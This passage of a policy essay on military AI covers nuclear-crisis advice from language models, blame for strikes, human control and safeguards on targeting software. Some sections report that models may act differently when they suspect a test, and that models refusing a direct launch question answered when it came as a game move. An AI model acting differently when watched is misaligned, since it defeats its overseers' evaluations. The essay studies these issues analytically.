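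Users can make a model's advice less escalatory by changing the prompt. Elbaum and Panter told a small model, Mistral-7B, to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, and its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs per setting are weak evidence for that. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always surrendered would score very well. Users can also push the advice towards war, perhaps without meaning to, by adding a deadline or asking how to win.

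A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that advice at least once, and could then show the leader only that answer. A headquarters should therefore keep every answer and show how much they vary.

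#### Whether the model treats it as a game

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a simulation. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. A real crisis would presumably not be presented as a game, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily the models would recommend a launch.

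The error can also go the other way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of cybersecurity incidents in simulated settings, distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may act more recklessly than it would in reality, while one that believes somebody is testing its safety may act more carefully. In a majority of samples, most of the models in that study considered whether the services they reached were simulated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that models could reasonably suspect a test when nobody would yet give them such a task in reality. Advising on a nuclear crisis is surely a task of that kind.

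Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research showing that the effect of this awareness varies in size and direction from model to model. No single correction would therefore convert rates measured in simulations into rates for a real crisis.

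### Arguing the other side

A model used to challenge a judgement does not have to be as reliable as one used to recommend an action. If satellites show an adversary's missile launchers leaving their base, staff who fear an attack could ask a model for five other explanations and the evidence that would support each. The launchers might be on exercise, or the adversary might be hiding them because it expects an attack itself. A correct explanation may prevent a war, even if the staff lose a few minutes on four useless ones.

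Any such list should include accidents, which happened in 86 percent of Payne's games, where the other side saw only an aggressive act. Panda and Reddie support using models this way, to help people think through an adversary's likely responses while people still make the decisions.

Models can also play the adversary while people practise. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, which began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The participants then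 disagreed over whether to keep pressing or hold back, a realistic problem for an alliance to rehearse.

Experts on Russia found ChatGPT too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it increased the pressure in small steps whatever NATO did. Wolfe thinks this was partly because the prompt penalised escalation. ChatGPT was too restrained to play Russia convincingly, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons with little hesitation, and the instructions probably strongly influenced both results. Officers who practise only against an opponent as predictable as ChatGPT could come to expect that a real one will never escalate suddenly.

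In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. To explore the many ways a crisis might develop, he ran detailed scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reports that exercises with people led to similar conclusions, but this agreement is weaker evidence because he had already given the model lessons from such exercises. The method may still help planners find routes to war they have overlooked, which they can then examine themselves.

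Wolfe set out to test the model rather than the attachés, and Keay reports no comparison between leaders who used his simulations and leaders who didn't. Their work therefore shows that models can produce useful material for discussion, but not that the material helps people make better decisions.

A trial could test whether a model that suggests rival explanations helps people judge why an adversary is moving its forces. The organisers would invent crises and decide the true explanation for each in advance. They would randomly give some teams the model, others a human devil's advocate, and the rest no help. Each team would state how likely it considered each explanation. If the model helps, its teams should give the true explanation a higher probability than the other teams do. In some of the crises, the true explanation would have to be an attack, because otherwise a model that always found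 an innocent explanation would appear to help.

### Advice on whether to go to war

Leaders could also ask a model whether to start a war. Two of the tests in just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is justified, depend partly on forecasts. A war should have a reasonable prospect of success, and a limited strike should be unlikely to grow into a larger war.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, rejects most of the case for AI advice on these forecasts, but he takes it seriously. The argument is that leaders often wrongly expect wars to be quick and easy, and some have started wars out of revenge, fear or frustration. Many experts also wrongly expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly in 2022. A model has no career to protect or humiliation to avenge, and it can search far more evidence than a cabinet can.

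Renic first objects that success means different things in different wars. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model that learns from past wars has to treat such outcomes as comparable. It may also give too much weight to what armies can count, such as tanks and money, and too little to morale and luck. American leaders made this mistake in Vietnam, where they relied on body counts and underestimated their enemy's will to fight.

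Better data would do less to answer the second objection. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good model would surely have predicted a quick military victory. It would have been right, but the state then collapsed. Renic fears that leaders who have a precise military forecast will spend less time considering what a just peace would require and what it is worth.

The interventions in Vietnam and Libya went wrong without AI, so they cannot show that AI narrows leaders' thinking. A leader could also ask a model what might happen after victory. Suppose the model estimates an 80 percent chance of taking the capital within a month and a 30 percent chance of a stable government five years later. The second estimate could start the debate Renic wants, but somebody has to ask for it, and a leader who has already decided on war may prefer not to.

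Fluent advice could also narrow the debate if everyone gets it from the same model. If the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of intelligence each consult that model before a meeting and arrive with similar recommendations, their agreement looks like three independent opinions but may be little more than one. Asking them to write down their own views before consulting the model would preserve some of the disagreement, though they might still defer to it afterwards.

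Governments can at least find out what influences a model's advice before they use it. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes a simple test, which involves varying seven details of a proposed military intervention, including the number of civilian casualties, and giving the model each version 100 times. A model whose answer barely changed as the expected deaths rose would be a poor adviser on whether a war was justified.

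Matlin would go much further, arguing in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) that no wargame that uses language models should inform plans, policy or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for that use. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the dangers, and the official who keeps asking until the model recommends a threat would be doing something close to it. Matlin's demand seems right for a model that recommends actions in a crisis, given how much the answers change from one run to the next. It seems too strict for a planning exercise held months before any crisis, in which a model only suggests explanations that people then check against other evidence.

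## What makes a person responsible for a strike

An officer who approves a target suggested by a program, or a president who follows a model's advice, has formally made a decision. But if civilians die, it may be unfair to put all the blame on that person.

To be fully responsible for a strike, a person should know what will happen, be able to check, have time to think and be free to refuse. These four conditions come from the excuses people normally accept, since they blame someone less for causing harm if any of the four was missing. A fifth condition, a record of the decision, lets others hold the person to account afterwards.

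### Five conditions

**Knowledge of the system.** The person has to know what the software can and cannot detect. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but only because it detected snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Suppose a program that searches for rocket launchers has learned to detect tyre tracks in the same way. An officer who knows only its test score will trust it on a farm, where tyre tracks are common. Officers can hardly discover such a flaw themselves, so testers have to look for it and tell them.

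*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a cockpit display on which AI turns radar and other data into moving icons that indicate friend or foe. A pilot who sees only the icon can decide whether to attack an enemy aircraft, but has to rely on the software to identify it as an enemy. A second sensor or an answer on the radio would give the pilot evidence beyond the icon for judging whether the aircraft is an enemy.

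**Time.** Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, quotes an Israeli officer who gave each of Lavender's targets 20 seconds and admitted to having "zero added-value as a human". A thick file of evidence would not have helped, because nobody could read it in that time. Some emergencies leave only seconds to act, but a person can prepare beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system when two aircraft are about to collide. A pilot who failed to check before the flight how the system would behave may be responsible for a crash, even if nothing could have prevented it at the last moment.

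**Authority to refuse without penalty.** Someone whose job is to approve targets has this authority if they can reject one without harming their career. It doesn't allow soldiers to ignore any order they dislike. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to resolve a dangerous situation while an AI greyed out the actions it considered unsafe. Some participants could choose from six actions, and others from four, two or one. The AI was always right, but participants with only one action available had nothing to decide. An armed force can similarly leave officers without a real choice by denying promotion to those who reject too many targets.

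**A record** of the strike should show who approved it, what the software recommended and what other evidence that person saw. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, operators had sent it to a petrol station and left an AI system to choose what to hit there. Investigators found the computer on board, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which kinds of object the system could attack. But the code does not show who approved the system's use or what that person knew about its limits. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that engineers could trace why older automated weapons failed, while trained models behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. If nobody can reconstruct why a program chose a target, a record of what the approving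 officer saw matters more.

### Legal duties

The duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out. An officer who approves a target nominated by a program therefore has to do whatever is feasible to verify it, and cannot pass that duty to the program. The planners who chose where the program should search share the duty. A programmer who wrote the code years earlier probably doesn't count as planning the attack.

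Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, command responsibility makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule is poorly suited to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a crowded town is still directly responsible for the attack.

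Honest mistakes are harder to punish because criminal law usually requires knowledge and intent. Courts may be unable to convict someone who approved a wrong target in good faith, even if a government wants a person held responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, concludes that the law needs rules that do not depend on individual intent alone.

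### Human judgement and human control

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, according to the Mitchell Institute (2024). Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, takes this to mean that people rather than computers must stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

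A commander can exercise judgement entirely before a launch, by studying an area, setting a weapon to attack only radars and deciding to send it. Control suggests that somebody can still affect what happens after launch, for example by calling the weapon back when a bus stops beside a radar.

People who use the word "control" disagree about what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while another scholar, Roorda, thinks careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes letting machines act within limits set by a commander's intent, partly because an enemy can jam or exploit a constant link to an operator.

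Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two tests to make "meaningful human control" more precise:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

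Tracking has to hold in situations that did not occur as well as in the one that did. The system should detect children if they are at the target and act as the responsible people would want, but it should not report children who are not there. The wolf program fails this test even on the pictures it got right, because it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires both kinds of understanding in the same person. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody would then pass the test, even though everyone acted in good faith. This could easily happen because a commander would need to know so much. A list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, includes whether the weapon can operate within the law in that place,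 whether staff can switch it off immediately and whether an enemy could take it over.

An attack can pass both tests and still be wrong. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon to kill civilians, the weapon is responding to human reasons, though terrible ones, and its actions can be traced to someone who understands them. The tests also reveal little about the officer who approves each target. A senior commander could satisfy the tracing test even if that officer has no time to check the target and no freedom to refuse.

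Another problem, raised by Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that the relevant reasons do not always favour one answer. One plan may be riskier for soldiers and another riskier for civilians, and two conscientious commanders could choose differently. If the software chooses between the plans, no person has made that choice, even if either plan is defensible.

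### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem and argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for its actions. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

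Sparrow applied the argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers could not foresee everything the aircraft would learn, and may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

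He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because someone must answer for killing even an enemy, and the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. Making the commander answer for everything would meet that obligation but could be unjust to the commander.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that act on reasons of their own. He grants that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where an officer who opens fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits that comparison fairly well. It exploded short of its target, which was probably some propane tanks. But whoever sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, with software that could select what to hit, accepted the danger to people nearby.

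The same is true of a swarm of ten drones that, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago. Its Ukrainian maker said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Anyone who launches such a swarm has decided to attack everybody in the area and is responsible for finding out who is there.

Some philosophers think the gap can be closed even for more independent machines. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro, the management professor who wants to settle questions of judgement in advance, describes how this could work. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more to blame than one who followed sound procedures, and a procurement officer would be accountable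 for buying a system without proper checks. Military justice already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing.

This seems right for most failures, but it could fail to cover a strike in which everyone acted reasonably and civilians still died. Such accidents also happen without AI. Sparrow accepts them as exceptions but objects to weapons that would make them typical. Whether AI weapons would make them typical depends on how well armed forces test the weapons and how narrowly they use them.

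Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone senior enough could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Blaming that person would then be much less unfair, because they volunteered. But *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody who can explain why a decision was made. A general who accepted responsibility in this way could resign or go to prison, but might be no better able than anyone else to tell a family why the machine targeted their house.

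### Blame that falls on the wrong person

In practice people can usually find somebody to blame, and it may be whoever happened to be nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the operator takes the blame.

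Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The control room did not directly show information that the automatic system had about the cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks without shutting the reactor down. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to accounts that blame only them.

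A military reviewer could easily end up in the same position. A government that promises a person will approve every strike also ensures that there will be a person to blame. The five conditions help correct this because, when one is missing, investigators can ask who could have provided it. If a reviewer had only seconds for each target, the commander who set the pace deserves more of the blame. If nobody told the reviewer about a known weakness in the software, the testers or the supplier may deserve it. In the Minab case, the senior commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data had far more control over the outcome than the crew that fired the missiles.

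Spreading the blame can also go too far. An officer who had a recent photograph, an hour to look at it and the freedom to refuse, but approved the strike without looking, should not be able to blame the software's designer.

### Deciding in advance or facing the target

Santoro thinks the most important judgements belong in design, rules and testing. His opponents often say only a soldier on the spot can read the signs that a white van is dangerous, such as its timing or movement. He replies that if those signs are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model could learn them too, and that if the situation is too unusual for a model trained on a lot of data, a frightened, tired person may do no better. Experiments on how people check machines give some support to his distrust of last-minute corrections.

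Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes the opposite case in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for 20 hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

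Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but should not have made the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But on a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that software calculates probabilities without understanding any of this.

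Ramos's story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since he was an experienced leader with good support and still made the kind of mistake Santoro expects. It is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos knew his men and their equipment, had several sources and could have held fire, so he was responsible for the decision even though it was wrong. Meeting the five conditions doesn't guarantee a good decision.

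Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, offer a way to divide the problem. They distinguish prediction, which means filling in missing information, from judgement, which means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In the case of the white van, prediction supplies *p*, the probability that it carries a bomb. Judgement supplies the harm of each mistake. If the only choices are to attack or let the van pass, attacking is better when:

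***p* × harm of letting a bomb through > (1 − *p*) × harm of attacking an innocent van**

If a commander considers attacking an innocent van nine times as bad as letting a bomb through, the probability *p* that the van carries a bomb must be above 90 percent to justify an attack. Santoro wants commanders to set that ratio in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay agree that when people can specify a judgement precisely beforehand, one decision can cover many cases, which tends to move power to the top of an organisation.

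But they consider automation risky when the goal is clear and the data are poor, and give targeting errors as an example. A 90 percent threshold does not protect people if the program assigns 95 percent to vans that are harmless half the time. The formula also leaves out any third choice, such as moving everyone behind a wall until the van stops, which a soldier at a checkpoint might see.

Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more valuable, because as predictions become easier to produce, armed forces will need to make more decisions about how to use them. They expect even junior soldiers to need better judgement, since many situations are too varied for anyone to settle in advance. Needing this judgement does not guarantee that armed forces will fund it. Israel's Unit 8200, for example, cut Arabic specialists as its use of AI grew.

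Moving judgement upstream also makes it more important that senior people understand the systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that senior commanders may decide to deploy a system with only a general idea of what it can do, while unit leaders know which of their people can handle it. Rules made by senior commanders would need regular correction from unit leaders.

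Mercy is hard to write into rules because it often means sparing someone even when the law allows the attack. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed describes asking his platoon commander in Ukraine in 2022 for permission to drop a grenade from a drone on a Russian observation post. The commander refused because the sector was quiet, an attack would bring revenge, and nobody needed to die. A rule against attacks in quiet sectors might have had the same result, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand and be willing to give up lawful targets.

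Reed acknowledges that human restraint can collapse, recalling a former soldier's account of men in one of his units shooting bound prisoners. Heller (2023) similarly objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. Removing emotion does not guarantee restraint either. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial wars and genocides involved systematic violence.

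The two sides could agree on more than their essays suggest. Rules set in advance could limit what soldiers may attack, while the person facing the target could always choose to hold fire. This would allow mercy without allowing attacks outside the rules out of anger or exhaustion. Santoro objects to last-minute intervention as the main safeguard, but here it would be an additional one. However, a soldier who spares a van with a bomb in it may get other people killed. An armed force that wants its soldiers to use this freedom would have to accept some of those deaths, and not punish a reasonable decision to hold fire because it turned out badly.

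## Which uses to speed up, and the conditions for those that bear on force

A soldier's freedom to hold fire is worth little if the software only ever supplies reasons to shoot. A force that wants selective acceleration therefore has to know how each tool will affect that choice before buying it. Four questions help to sort the tools:

1. **Does the output give a reason to hold fire or to fire?** If a reason to hold fire is wrong, the force usually loses time or a target. If a reason to fire is wrong, it may kill people who threatened nobody.
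2. **Does the tool add or remove time before an irreversible act?** The act can be a missile launch, but it can also be a farmer's step onto a mine.
3. **Can testers measure its errors beforehand?** They can bury mines in a field and count how many a drone finds, but they cannot stage a nuclear attack.
4. **How easily could somebody turn it to the opposite use?** A tool for protecting people might help to attack them, and a tool for finding targets might help to rule them out.

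| Use | Reason to fire or hold fire | Time before an irreversible act | Can testers measure its errors? | Opposite use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine detection | Neither | Adds | Yes, on realistic ground | Possible: an army can use it to attack through a minefield |
| Casualty triage | Neither | Adds, for the worst injured | Yes, against medical records | Unlikely |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Neither | Prevents the crash itself | Yes, in test flights | Unlikely |
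| Civilian-presence alerts | Hold fire | Adds | Partly, in staged trials | Easy: the same program can search for people to attack |
| Missile-warning cross-checks | Either, depending on the result | Adds, if the check is quick | Poorly, for lack of real attacks | Easy: confirmation can speed up a launch |
| Target nomination | Fire | Usually removes | Partly: better for tanks than for people | Easy: the same search can find reasons to spare a target |
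| Autonomous attack | Fire | Removes the last chance to refuse | Partly, in narrow settings | Possible: operators can set it to warn instead of fire |

Armed forces have good reason to adopt AI quickly for mine detection, triage and collision avoidance, because these tools don't influence decisions to attack. The same is true of civilian alerts, provided there are limits on who may use the data behind them. Missile-warning checks are harder to classify because nobody can test them on a real attack. They are safest when they supply facts that officers can confirm. Target nomination and autonomous attack make the use of force more likely, and a cautious military would delay them until it had met strict conditions.

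### Saving lives without choosing targets

The clearest results come from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which briefly takes control of a fighter aircraft from its pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes cause 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS*.

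Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an earlier count, and says the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from F-16s crashing into the ground.

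These are counts of individual cases, not results from a controlled trial, but some cases leave little doubt. A student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had already begun to level the diving aircraft when the pilot came round.

The system can safely act without permission because hills don't move, testers can fly at them repeatedly, and a false alarm usually causes nothing worse than a sharp climb. It helps an air force fight by preserving pilots and jets, but it plays no part in choosing what they attack. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. On 2 December 2026 the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system in Israel's F-16s.

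Mine detection could help far more people, but the results are weaker. Scientific American reports that clearing Ukraine's mines could take more than 750 years with current resources, and that one team's drones have a detection rate of about 90 percent. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) describes a United Nations trial in central Ukraine in May 2024, in which organisers laid 33 real but defused munitions in two areas and invited seven organisations to find them. The best two each found just over 55 percent.

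One of those two used only optical cameras and found 78 percent of the items on the surface in the more heavily mined area. The other added a magnetometer, which detects metal, and found 67 percent of the buried items there. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines. The organisers had buried the items only the day before, so freshly dug earth probably revealed some of them, and mines in old minefields may be harder to find.

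The gap between 90 and 55 percent may come from different terrain, mines or counting methods. Common tests would help, but *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks in realistic conditions remain limited. The British Army used dozens of replica munitions in a trial it announced in April 2026. Army Recognition's *British Army Tests AI Drone for Landmine Detection* reports that the army could quickly retrain its models for new threats and terrain, which matters because an enemy can change the mines it lays.

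Even a detector that misses almost half of all mines is useful for finding minefields. Suppose a field contains four mines and a drone has a 55 percent chance of finding each one, independently. It will find at least one 96 percent of the time, so deminers will know to go there. But it will find all four only 9 percent of the time, so nobody should rely on it to cross the field safely. If all four are buried plastic mines, it may well find none.

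Evidence that AI speeds up this work in the field is thin. Kyaw Lin Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* compares two teams from Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, over six weeks in Ukraine in 2025. Each team worked about 325 person-hours and mapped two hazardous areas. The team with AI mapped 39,072 square metres, about twice the other team's 18,655. But the teams surveyed different villages, and the team with AI may have had larger minefields to map.

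The team with AI flew drones for twice as long as the other team but spent almost the same time analysing the images, 46 person-hours against 44.5. The software may therefore have roughly halved the analysis needed for each hour of flight, though two teams are too few to be sure.

Triage software ranks wounded people by how urgently they need treatment. In *Triage in major incidents*, Xu, Malik and colleagues (2023) trained programs on the records of about 135,000 injured adults in England and Wales and tested them on 58,000 others. The best existing checklist, which the British military uses, identified 68.2 percent of the patients who needed urgent life-saving treatment. A new checklist based on breathing, chest injury and mental state identified 73.0 percent. Adding whether the wound was blunt or penetrating raised this to 77.9 percent.

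The longer version recognised 97.6 percent of urgent cases among 5,956 patients treated at British military medical facilities abroad, mostly combat casualties from Iraq and Afghanistan. That figure overstates how well the program performed, because its ability to tell urgent patients from the rest fell from 0.817 to 0.778, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It probably caught more urgent patients by marking more people as urgent, since 82 percent of these patients had penetrating wounds, compared with 3 percent of those it had learned from. If it marks ten patients as urgent and there are helicopter places for only two, a medic still has to choose which two to send.

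Other programs follow patients over time. *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport* (Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues, 2025) used the vital signs of 2,809 patients to predict up to 15 minutes ahead who would need an intervention such as a blood transfusion. Robots may also help to find the wounded. In 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded $1.5 million to RoboScout, the team that won its *Triage Challenge*. Under the rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately machines located and classified casualties. Only a fifth depended on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated in time, which is the number a buyer would most want to know.

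### A person starts the attack, and software can stop it

Auto GCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system, can only steer an aircraft away from the ground. Targeting software can follow the same principle if it is allowed to block an attack by itself but only a person can start one. For example, if a program finds a hospital at a target's coordinates, it could lock the approval button until an officer has examined the evidence and recorded a reason for going ahead.

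In the earlier example of an alert that wrongly flagged a tenth of safe strikes, such a lock would needlessly delay 95 strikes in 1,000. An enemy could also exploit it by painting a red cross on an ammunition store to protect it from attack. If the lock comes on too often, officers will learn to type the same reason every time. The rule also does nothing about an officer who starts every attack the program suggests, so it cannot protect civilians on its own.

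Some defences must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can fire automatically. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, 2025) notes that crews enable this setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure. A person still starts the attack by switching on the gun for a limited time and purpose. The danger is that a force extends this exception to aircraft, and then to vehicles.

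The US Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that only recommends targets. That software is used earlier in the targeting cycle and can determine which people and buildings an officer considers attacking, so it needs its own conditions.

### Recent and independent evidence

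A limit on the age of target data would keep software from offering a target for approval if nobody had checked it recently. Errors build up as records age. If 2 percent of the buildings on a list of 1,000 targets changed their use each year, about 2 entries would be wrong after a month, 20 after a year and 183 after ten years.

The right age limit for a target record depends on the target. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, while a bunker inside a mountain may serve the same purpose for decades. Each record also needs the date of the latest image and the date an analyst last considered what the building was for, because a satellite can photograph a school every week without anyone noticing that it is a school.

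Such a limit takes up analysts' time and satellite time, and some real targets will drop off the list until somebody checks them again. An officer in a hurry can also renew the date without checking the target, or bypass the limit, as senior commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. An inspector who rechecked a random sample of renewed records would soon find the false renewals.

A recent photograph helps reviewers less if they see only the software's interpretation of it. They need at least one piece of evidence that the recommendation did not rely on. If a program nominates a house as a target because of phone data, reviewers could check drone video of who goes in and out. The software would have to list its sources so that reviewers could choose one it had not used.

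The program's own confidence score is not independent evidence, as the Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting model showed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) warns that militaries generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically, and that officers may cross-check less because they assume the system has already done it.

Requiring independent evidence can limit what a force is able to watch and strike. A drone that spends an hour over one house cannot watch another, and the force would have to give up some targets for which it has only one source. The rule can also fail unnoticed, because two reports from different agencies may come from the same informant, so each report needs a traceable origin.

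### Limits on pace

A minimum review time prevents approval within seconds, but an officer can spend most of it waiting instead of checking the evidence. A cap on approvals is harder to evade. If each reviewer may approve only 20 targets in an eight-hour shift, they have an average of 24 minutes for each. The cap also gives reviewers a reason to save their approvals for the targets with the best evidence.

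American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran over 40 days. With one reviewer for each target, this cap would have required 650 shifts, or about 16 a day, and the first day's 1,000 strikes would have required 50 shifts. Those are modest numbers, but the force would have to train the reviewers before the war. Commanders could also evade the cap by appointing unqualified reviewers or by counting a whole compound as one target.

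Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the pressure to do so comes from leaders who see software finish one part of a job in minutes and may then underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgements need.

Their study of air operations also suggests a better use for the time saved. American planners begin preparing a day's air missions 72 hours ahead. They close the target list 36 hours before the missions because a late addition can disrupt the whole schedule of aircraft, crews and weapons. Software could cut the scheduling, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, to a few hours. Planners could then add targets much later, with less time to check them. But they could also drop a doubtful target at the last minute and reassign its aircraft, so rejecting a target would no longer waste a mission. A sensible rule would allow late removals freely and send every late addition through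 the full review.

### Planted errors

Reviewers can miss mistakes even when they have time and good evidence. A small team can test them by planting false nominations, such as a school labelled as a barracks, among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and reject 30 real nominations that turn out to be wrong. If real and planted errors are equally hard to spot, those 30 are about 60 percent of all the real errors, so there were about 50 and the reviewers missed about 20.

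The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 50 to 69 percent. If they catch 6 out of 10, the interval runs from about 31 to 83 percent, which is too wide to be very useful.

Planting 100 false nominations among 5,000 real ones adds only 2 percent to the reviewers' workload. It may also keep them alert, since people check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. The serious danger is that somebody attacks a planted target, so a separate system would have to hold the list of false nominations and keep them from reaching a weapon.

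A commander who wants good scores could ask for errors that are easy to catch. The team that writes the errors should therefore report to someone else and base them on mistakes that real reviewers have missed.

### Qualified operators and usable logs

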